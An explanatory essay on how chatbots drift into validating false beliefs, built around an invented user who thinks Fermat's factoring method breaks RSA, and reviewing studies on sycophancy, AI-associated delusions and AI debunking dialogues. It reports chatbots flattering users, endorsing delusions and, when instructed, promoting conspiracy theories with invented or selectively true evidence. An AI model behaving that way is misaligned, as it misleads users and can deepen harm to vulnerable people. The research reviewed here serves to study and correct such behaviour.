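# Bringing Outside Evidence and Fact-Checks into Escalating AI Conversations

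## How conversations escalate and how outside evidence is put into them

A grounding intervention is any step that brings outside information into a conversation with an AI chatbot to correct its course. In conversations that need one, a person typically makes a claim, the chatbot agrees and adds to it, and the person comes back more confident. After hours or weeks, both treat as settled a claim that hardly anyone outside the conversation would believe. Two AI agents working together can do this to each other without a person involved. In either case, an *escalating conversation* is a dialogue in which each side's replies raise the other's confidence in a claim that outside evidence does not support.

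The obvious remedy is to fetch outside evidence. The chatbot can search the web, a tool can check the claim, or a separate program can add a fact-check to the conversation unasked. It is disputed whether any of this changes the belief, and the dispute is partly about what information a chatbot uses when it replies.

### What a chatbot works from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model stores no record of the conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software puts together one long text from which the model generates its reply.

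This text is called the *context*. It begins with a system message written by the company. Anthropic publishes the ones for its chatbot Claude on its *System Prompts* page, and they give the current date and encourage certain ways of answering. The earlier messages from both sides come next. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, also includes retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories. A reply therefore depends on both what the model learned in training and the information in the context, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad explain in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). By the fortieth message, whatever the chatbot wrote in its third is part of the material it works from, and a correction can reach the model only as more text in the context.

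*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. Researchers have measured it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives examples ranging from agreeing with false facts to approving of the user's conduct in a quarrel, so a model that does well on one test may not do well on another.

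Training is part of the cause. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward when they adjust the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that such feedback can encourage sycophancy. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or choices.

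A wish for approval may only partly explain why models defer to users. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a sentence backing a wrong answer, attributed to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models switched answers for every kind of source, and far more often for a credible outside source than for the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that much of the deference to users comes from a general tendency to revise answers based on context, with too much weight given to unsupported assertions. Corrections depend on the same tendency that leads models to accept users' errors. It also leads them to accept false corrections, since the trusted sources in these trials were always wrong.

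### An invented case

Martin, an invented user, is a retired surveyor who likes numbers. He has read that RSA, a common encryption scheme, relies on a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and that anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. Playing with small cases, he notices that 77 + 4 is 81. Since 4 is 2 squared and 81 is 9 squared, he tries 9 − 2 and 9 + 2 and gets 7 and 11, the primes that make 77. The same method works for 91, because 91 + 9 is 100, and 10 − 3 and 10 + 3 are 7 and 13. He tries forty products, and it works for all of them.

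Martin asks a chatbot whether the pattern is real. The chatbot correctly says it is and compliments him. He asks whether it applies to the numbers in RSA keys, and the chatbot replies, again correctly, that in principle it does. Over the next few evenings, the words "in principle" disappear from the conversation. The chatbot names the method, helps Martin write it up, and agrees that he should warn his bank before he publishes. By then it has endorsed a false claim, his reasoning and his excitement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) takes these three targets of sycophantic agreement from a typology by Du and colleagues.

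Martin has rediscovered a method that Pierre de Fermat described in the 1640s. It always works eventually, but the number of squares to try is half the difference between the two primes. That is two squares for 77, three for 91, and a number some 300 digits long for an ordinary RSA key. Martin's only mistake is concluding that the pattern breaks encryption. This makes the case harder than a plain error of fact, because most of what a search turns up about the pattern will be true and will seem to support him.

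### How agreement builds on agreement

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure this kind of loop in the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots, 390,447 messages in all. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. About 15% of the users' messages did, and about 29% of the chatbots'. The team then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades with each turn. For a message from either party:

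log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β(self) × z(self) + β(other) × z(other)

Here α is the speaker's baseline, each z is the sum of the faded effects of earlier messages along one path, and β is the strength of that path.

| Path of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the party influenced |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
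| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but fades almost immediately. The chatbot's influence on the user starts weaker but exceeds it after about two turns. When delusional messages arrive faster than their effects fade, the effects accumulate. The largest accumulated effect, on average, was the chatbot's influence on itself, at 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that its next message endorses the delusion.

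A version of the model without the path from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse. That counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo people who would have gone the same way alone, but it doesn't refute it, because the method shows only that one party's messages help to predict the other's, not that they cause them. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. About a third of the user messages that the labelling model flagged as delusional were not delusional according to a majority of human raters. If the result still holds, the strongest influence in Martin's context after a few weeks is the chatbot's own earlier enthusiasm, and a paragraph about Fermat has to counteract all of it.

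Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Replies that risked distorting a user's view of reality most often did so by validating what the user already believed, and less often by fabricating information. Most of the patterns they identified escalated during the conversation. A checker that looks only for false statements by the chatbot would miss much of this validation.

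### How common the documented cases are

The newest clinical figure comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In three, it had apparently triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. The count includes only cases where a clinician learned of the chatbot use and recorded it, so the true number at that hospital is probably higher.

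Companies report larger numbers, using looser definitions. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion, such as a reply that confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of the conversations they sampled (about one in 1,300), and signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that Bergson and colleagues quote and that the newsletter Platformer put at 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure is a better measure of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of how much it harms them.

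Reports from people affected show what these cases look like, but not how common they are, because people choose whether to send them in. The Human Line Project, a support group, had received 350 reports by March 2026, according to Futurism. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had clinicians code 185 reports that the group collected. The clinicians found delusions clearly present in 102, and validation by the chatbot in 50 of those. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious (47 of the 102). Sixteen involved a belief in a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, like Martin's.

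*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 affected users to build tests, and found that contemporary chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals, as did the earlier models that first drew attention to the problem. "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not a diagnosis, and the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* cautions that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause it. Nobody has a good count of people like Martin, who may have a false belief without being ill.

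### Three ways to bring evidence in

In the simplest arrangement, the model does its own searching. Its context includes a description of a search tool. When the model produces a query instead of a reply, the software runs the query and adds a list of titles and short extracts to the context. The model can then request a full page, search again or answer. Fetching documents and adding their text to the model's context is called *retrieval*.

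The weakness is that the same model writes the query, with the same weeks of conversation in its context. Searching for "factoring by adding squares" should lead to Fermat quickly, but "new square-pattern attack on RSA" may lead to write-ups by other people in Martin's position. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that when each search builds on the last, one mistaken link can send the rest towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

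*Claim verification* gives the job to a tool that works through fixed steps:

1. It extracts a checkable statement from the conversation.
2. It writes a query for evidence on that statement.
3. It ranks the sources that come back, by relevance and reliability.
4. It judges whether each source supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It returns a verdict along with the evidence.

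The verdict depends on which claim the tool extracts. If it extracts "adding a square to the product of two primes can reveal the primes", the verdict is *true*, and Martin can cite it as support for his method. The verdict is *false* only if the tool extracts "this method recovers the primes of a real RSA key in a usable time". Ranking the retrieved pages can also mislead, since several may derive from one article, and Huang warns against treating such repetition as corroboration.

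Huang's review also covers methods that apply similar checks to the model's own draft. RARR searches for evidence about the draft, checks whether the draft agrees with it, and revises the draft if it doesn't. The revision can change what the draft was meant to convey. CoVe prompts the model to write and answer questions about its draft, but the answers can repeat the draft's mistakes because they come from the same model.

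*Fact-check insertion* uses a separate process that monitors the conversation, identifies claims that need checking, and adds the verdict and its evidence without anyone having asked. OpenAI already runs a similar system for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not for false beliefs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a separately trained model writes and ChatGPT uses when it replies.

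### Where the text goes in, and who sees it

All three arrangements end with a piece of text that has to go somewhere.

| Where the text enters | What the chatbot reads | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The full text, for as long as it stays in the context | Normally nothing |
| Tool result | The full result | Often just a link or a line that a search took place |
| Note on the screen | Nothing, unless the software also copies the note into the context | The full note |
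| Second conversation | Nothing, unless someone carries the answer back | The answer, if the user opened the conversation himself |

Anthropic's developer documentation describes system messages that developers can place mid-conversation, including a trial version that the model reads only for the current turn. A correction delivered in that version could produce one sober reply and be absent from the next. If the correction is a note on the screen that stays out of the model's context, Martin reads that his method is Fermat's, but the chatbot hasn't received the note and continues with the letter to the bank. If only the model receives the correction, Martin sees its tone change and can't tell why. A second conversation has the advantage of leaving the weeks of agreement behind, but somebody has to start it and phrase the question fairly.

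The label on the text matters too. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave particular weight to an answer that arrived as the official result of a lookup tool, but most gave nearly as much weight to a user's report that the tool had returned it. Martin could therefore tell his chatbot that another program had confirmed his method, and the chatbot might give that claim almost as much weight as a real check.

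### Where evidence can fail

Counter-evidence has to pass through seven stages before it changes someone's mind, and it can get lost at any of them. In Martin's case, the counter-evidence is that the method is old and far too slow to use on real keys.

1. Someone or something has to seek it. Martin asks for help with the wording of his letter, a request that seems to call for no facts, and the chatbot runs no search.
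2. The search has to retrieve it. The chatbot searches for the method under the name it invented for it, finds no earlier work, and reports that the idea appears to be new.
3. The model has to open it. An article on Fermat's method is among the results, but the short extract explains only that the method factors odd numbers. The part about speed is further down a page that the model never requests.
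4. The model has to use it. The whole article is now in the context, and the reply draws on a different true fact: in 2022 a researcher broke the keys of some office printers with this very method, because their software had picked primes too close together.
5. The reply has to convey it. Nine paragraphs in, the chatbot mentions that efficiency "may be a consideration for larger keys".
6. Martin has to believe it. He reads in plain words that an ordinary key would outlast the universe, and answers that Fermat had no computer.
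7. It has to be retained, by him and in the context. He concedes the point on Tuesday and is back at the letter on Friday. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*: misinformation goes on shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted its correction. Meanwhile the software has condensed the old messages into a summary, and summaries, as Bousetouane notes, can omit critical details.

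Experiments that record only the chatbot's replies don't measure whether anyone believed them, and experiments that give people a finished correction don't test the steps that must succeed before a correction reaches them.

Replies in the middle of the list can also use retrieval without being grounded. A reply is grounded when the fetched text supports what it asserts, which fetching alone doesn't guarantee. Bousetouane observes that retrieved documents can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, adversarial or poorly ranked. Even a good document may not support every claim in the reply that cites it. For example, the chatbot might write that mathematicians have long recovered factors from squares, link to the article on Fermat, and add that Martin's version extends the idea to modern keys. The article supports only the first claim, but the link makes both look sourced.

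A grounded reply can still be false. Huang gives the example of a model asked who holds an office today. If its source passage names the previous holder and the model copies that name, the answer is faithful to the source but wrong. Similarly, if Martin's chatbot retrieves a blog post announcing the end of RSA and reports it accurately, the reply is grounded in the post, but Martin is worse off than before.

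People who study these conversations disagree about what accurate evidence does and when to present it. Some think that accurate, specific information weakens most false beliefs when both the model and the person see it. Others think that once a chatbot has validated a belief, the person will reinterpret, discount or select evidence to preserve it. They draw on a Stanford study of chat logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), and on a simulated "factual sycophant", a chatbot that says only true things but chooses the ones that support what the user has just said. A third group thinks the facts should wait until someone has attended to the person, because a man who has stopped sleeping over a letter to his bank needs that attention before he needs a mathematical correction.

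## The case that evidence corrects false beliefs

Martin was convinced because his pattern worked forty times out of forty, and nobody has yet addressed that result. People who trust evidence to correct false beliefs think his situation is typical. They argue that many false beliefs survive because nobody has answered the believer's particular reasons, and that specific evidence against those reasons will at least weaken the belief. Someone who seems immune to facts may have heard only general denials, such as "experts consider RSA secure", which doesn't explain why Martin's pattern worked on all forty products.

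Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why the choice of evidence matters so much:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose Martin is 80% sure that his method breaks real keys, which is odds of 4 to 1. His forty successes shouldn't have raised that figure, because the method works on small products whether or not it is fast enough for large ones, so the fraction is 1. An article confirming that the method factors odd numbers doesn't change the odds either, for the same reason. But suppose he tries the product of two primes that are two million apart and has to work through a million squares. If having to do that is ten times more likely when the method is too slow for real keys than when it isn't, his odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. On this account, corrections often fail because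 they offer evidence that doesn't bear on the false belief, even though the person would have listened to evidence that did.

A rival view in psychology is that people defend beliefs that meet their needs. If a belief gives them a sense of control, certainty or uniqueness, or ties them to a group, they have reasons to want it and will look for flaws in any evidence against it. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*. It implies that even well-chosen facts should do very little to change these beliefs, which experiments can test.

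### Arguing with a person's own reasons

In the best-known test, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied belief in conspiracy theories, the textbook example of beliefs that facts can't change. They suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was generic. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, and many know far more about the theory than the person arguing with them.

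American adults recruited online described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. They then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade them out of the belief. The two exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs instead. Both groups then rated their sentences again.

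The two experiments included 2,190 believers. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group, which argued with the AI, than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief had barely changed. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had returned fully to their old belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

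A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the AI made in representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments, though there were too few of them to prove much. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories, which the conversations hadn't discussed, dropped by about three points.

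Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), a third to a half of its usual size. Even this smaller effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts never change committed believers' minds.

The model in the experiments had no search tool and drew its facts from training, so the results measure the effect of showing people accurate, tailored counter-evidence but leave open whether a chatbot like Martin's would find it. Unlike Martin's chatbot, the model was also instructed to disagree.

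### Whether the facts do the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the dialogue with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time. They wanted to find out whether the AI might persuade people because it is patient and courteous, or because it is a machine and seems to have no agenda.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
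| Nothing: the standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people, without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. A language model rated these conversations as having as much rapport-building as the standard dialogue. In the version where the AI only informed people, it dropped most of the rapport-building, and the effect was not detectably weaker. Belief fell more in conversations with more factual rebuttal and more citing of sources,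 while the amount of rapport made no difference.

The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so a warm tone may still add a little. The version without facts also left out sources and logical arguments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of facts alone. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that courtesy produced the effect and the evidence contributed nothing.

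Although ratings fell on average, 474 of the 1,058 participants who explained their final rating (excluding the version without facts) had not lowered theirs at all. Many of them complained of thin evidence or a lack of depth, and some thought the AI was biased. In the standard dialogue, the average fell from 80.5 to 69.6, which still indicates belief, so someone whose rating fell that much might well still act on the belief.

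A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary. The full dialogue cut belief by 14.6 points, and a chat about an unrelated topic cut it by 1.4. A single AI message tailored to the person's reasons cut it by 11.8, and the researchers estimate it had 79% of the dialogue's effect. This is encouraging for fact-check insertion, which also delivers a single message, provided the message answers the reasons the person gave.

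Reading a generic list of facts lowers belief much less than arguing with an AI does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Some participants argued with an AI about their theory of the event, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some chatted with an AI about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, arguing with the AI lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, which implies that the list itself lowered belief by only about one point.

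The dialogues were about half as effective on these newer theories as on older ones, as one would expect if evidence is what corrects false beliefs and little of it is available yet. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often asked questions and urged people to wait.

### Who seems to be speaking

If facts are what change people's minds, it shouldn't matter much who presents them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no difference in the effect. They also tested beliefs that experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief in these fell by 5 points, compared with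 10 for conspiracy theories. Martin's belief is closer to this second kind, so the headline figures may overstate how much evidence would change it.

Most of these experiments come from one circle of researchers, so a test by an outside group is valuable. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) objected that the 2024 participants had often picked theories with little bearing on their own lives. The killing of John F. Kennedy was the most popular topic, at 15%, and health made up only 8%. Ballot and colleagues used conspiracy theories about COVID-19 instead. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and rose slightly in the control group. It fell nearly twice as much among people who thought the same chatbot was human. These participants also saw their partner as more neutral, which statistically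 accounted for much of the difference.

So the effect held up in a different laboratory and on a more personal subject, at the lower end of the earlier range, but who delivered the correction did make a difference. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about two points to the effect, though even people with low trust moved by more than ten points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive when they had reason to think it was politically slanted. Martin may be more receptive to a correction from a chatbot he has come to regard as a colleague than to the same correction from a program he has never used.

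### When a chatbot built the belief

Participants in all of these experiments already held their beliefs beforehand, whereas in an escalating conversation the chatbot has helped to build the belief. One project comes close to that situation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 American adults.

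Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it strictly between 25 and 75 could continue. The software then assigned them at random to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the four studies the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, but the difference in size between these shifts could easily be due to chance. Large shifts were more common toward the truth, with 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the misleading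 AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI grew more after talking to it.

Everyone who had heard the AI's case for the theory then read a notice that it might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood. Next, they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier transcript, including the instructions to mislead, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had been before the AI argued for the theory.

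One participant in Study 2, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot agreed and supplied invented evidence. The participant began to call for people to stand up to those in power, and their confidence rose to 99%. After a corrective conversation that explained what aircraft trails are and rebutted the invented evidence, their confidence fell to 10%.

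On average, people whom the AI had misled and then corrected still finished six to ten points closer to believing the theory than people who had heard only the case against it. In Study 1, the misled group ended 5.8 points below its starting point and the other group ended 12.1 below. In Study 2, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. The gap isn't a clean measure of what the misinformation left behind, because the corrective conversation addressed particular false claims while the debunking conversation addressed the theory as a whole. It is, however, what older research on corrections would lead one to expect.

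The other studies varied the model and its instructions.

| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (Study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 |
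| Grok 4 (Study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but simply instructing it to be accurate cut the promotion of conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking about as strong as before. The share of false claims in the model's case for a theory fell from 23% to 6%. In the 15% of conversations where the model didn't argue for the theory at all, belief fell by 14.4 points. In many of these, the model drifted into arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, partly by choosing facts that were true but misleading. That tactic is part of the case for absorption.

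When GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This shows that a capable commercial model can resist an instruction to promote falsehoods, although the other three models tested did not.

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after hearing the argument, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect on what people would post. Debunking reduced willingness to share even, on average, among people whose private belief hadn't changed, so Martin might reconsider the letter even if he keeps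 his theory.

It's unclear how far the correction result applies to him. Unlike him, the participants began uncertain, and they were corrected minutes after the misleading conversation, whereas his correction would come weeks later. They were also told that the AI had been instructed to deceive them, and the researchers had no comparison group that got the rebuttals without being told this.

The disclosure may matter less than it seems. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, found no evidence that a correction works better when it explains that someone planted the false information on purpose. But their participants were reading reports of events. Learning that the partner you have just been talking to had instructions to mislead you is a more personal reason to distrust the source. Nobody could honestly tell Martin that,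 because his chatbot had no hidden instructions.

### What ordinary corrections achieve

Psychologists had been testing corrections, mostly with short written texts, for decades before chatbots could hold a conversation. They usually report results as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings), or as a correlation, *r*. An *r* of .35 is roughly a *d* of 0.75.

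Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found that corrections had an average effect of r = .35. The effect was .48 (d of about 1.1) for false claims the experimenters had made up, but only .14 (d of about 0.3) for false claims already circulating in the world. People fairly easily give up a belief they acquired ten minutes ago. The beliefs that GPT-4o inflated in the 2026 studies were partly recent too, which is one reason to expect a correction to do less for a belief someone has held for weeks.

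Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported a more discouraging result in their 2023 analysis of corrections to scientific misinformation. The average effect was d = 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to pooling two different quantities.

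Suppose people rate a claim at 20, move to 60 after reading misinformation, and come down to 40 after reading a correction. The correction has removed 20 points of the misinformation's effect, and 20 points remain. The 2023 analysis counted the removed points as positive and the remaining points as negative, then averaged them, so this correction would score zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect. When he analyses the two quantities separately, he gets +0.48 for the effect that corrections removed and −0.39 for the effect that remained.

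In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their measure on the grounds that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and that most experiments reported only one of the two quantities. They also point to signs of publication bias, since studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the record. They estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Corrections reduce false belief but leave much of it in place. Simmons warns against relying on any of the exact figures because the underlying studies differ so much.

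These values are much smaller than the d of 1.15 in the first 2024 experiment, partly because of how d is calculated. The debunking studies admitted only people who already believed, which made the standard deviation of the starting ratings small. In *Just the Facts* the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the standard dialogue and 24.6 after. Dividing the fall of 10.9 points by the first figure gives a d of 0.70. Costello and colleagues divide by the average of the two and report 0.54. Tailored dialogues probably do work better than ordinary corrections, as the comparison with the fact list suggests, but by less than the headline d values imply.

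### What a correction leaves behind

Misinformation can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which researchers call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment, in which people read ten to fifteen short messages about an unfolding event. In a well-known version about a warehouse fire, an early message suggests that flammable materials were stored carelessly, and a later message retracts this. When asked about the fire afterwards, people still rely on the retracted information, even when they can recall the correction.

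The influence that misinformation keeps after a correction is usually small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, put it at r = −.05 across 32 studies with 6,527 people. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, and when time had passed before the correction arrived, all conditions that resemble Martin's month. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation itself. If Martin's own chatbot told him plainly that it had been wrong, that might work better than the same words from a separate fact-checker.

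The usual explanation for why a withdrawn claim lingers is that people build a *mental model*, a connected account of what caused what, and removing one piece leaves a gap. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, many people prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. A good correction therefore supplies a replacement. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only withdraws the claim, from a refutation, which gives another explanation. Refutations work better, and the replacement should explain as much as the original did. Walter and Murphy's figures are consistent with this, since corrections that appealed to coherence reached r = .55, the highest value in their summary.

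For Martin, "your method does not break RSA" is a bare retraction that leaves him wondering why the pattern has never failed. A refutation would start by explaining why. If N is the product and he finds squares such that N + b² = a², then N = a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and the two factors are his primes. Every product of two odd primes fits this form, with b equal to half the difference between them. The pattern therefore holds for both small and large numbers, and Martin's observations are correct. But they don't show how long it takes to find b, so they don't support his conclusion that the method breaks RSA.

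According to the same review, when people elaborate on a false claim by working out its causes or imagining its consequences, their mental model of it becomes more entrenched. This is a risk in long conversations. Writing up the method, naming it and drafting a letter about its consequences are all forms of elaboration, and the chatbot has been helping with each.

Researchers once feared that a correction could leave people believing a false claim more strongly than before, which is called the backfire effect. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. Others suggested that repeating a myth in order to deny it could also backfire, by making the myth more familiar and therefore more believable. The idea spread widely, and some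 guides to debunking advised against repeating the myth.

Later attempts mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none had backfired. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, found no backfire from familiarity in four experiments, and concluded that providing a correction matters far more than the order in which myth and fact appear. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a repeat of a 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues in which three ways of debunking vaccine myths had failed. The new experiment found no backfire from either familiarity or fear.

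Some individuals can still become more convinced of a false belief after a correction, and an average can't rule that out. But there is little evidence that inserting a fact-check will usually strengthen the belief. It is more likely to have too little effect. The American Psychological Association similarly concluded in its 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, that detailed reasons help, and that the tone of the correction makes little difference.

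### How long it lasts and when to do it

The effect of the 2024 dialogues held steady over two months, which is unusual. The effects of corrections tend to fade, and *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats this as a central fact about corrections. Part of the problem may be that the correction becomes harder to remember while the belief stays easy to recall. In one of the paper's experiments, brief "accuracy reminders" that brought the correction back to mind made its effects last significantly longer. Software can easily deliver such a reminder, and one might keep Martin from going back to his letter.

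Costello and colleagues think the effects of their dialogues lasted because people had worked through arguments about their own reasons, which tends to change beliefs more durably than a passing impression does. If so, a correction should last longer if Martin works through the calculation than if he is only told the answer. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing such a correction with an equally accurate one that people only read, and following both groups for months.

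Corrections of particular claims last, but there is less evidence that people become better judges in general. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives its finding in its title. The evidence from the two shootings is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on his property. People who had gone through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk dialogues, Costello and colleagues found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower. Someone talked out of one discovery may still be open to the next, and will still have access to an agreeable chatbot.

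The evidence favours correcting a false claim soon after it appears. In Walter and Murphy's analysis, rebuttals had an effect of r = .38, compared with .16 for warnings given beforehand. Since delay and repetition both weaken a correction, the best moment in Martin's case was probably the evening when the words "in principle" dropped out. At that point he had only one false step to give up, and there was no letter yet. But the conversation looked harmless that evening, and a system that interrupted at every such step would interrupt constantly.

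### Minutes against weeks

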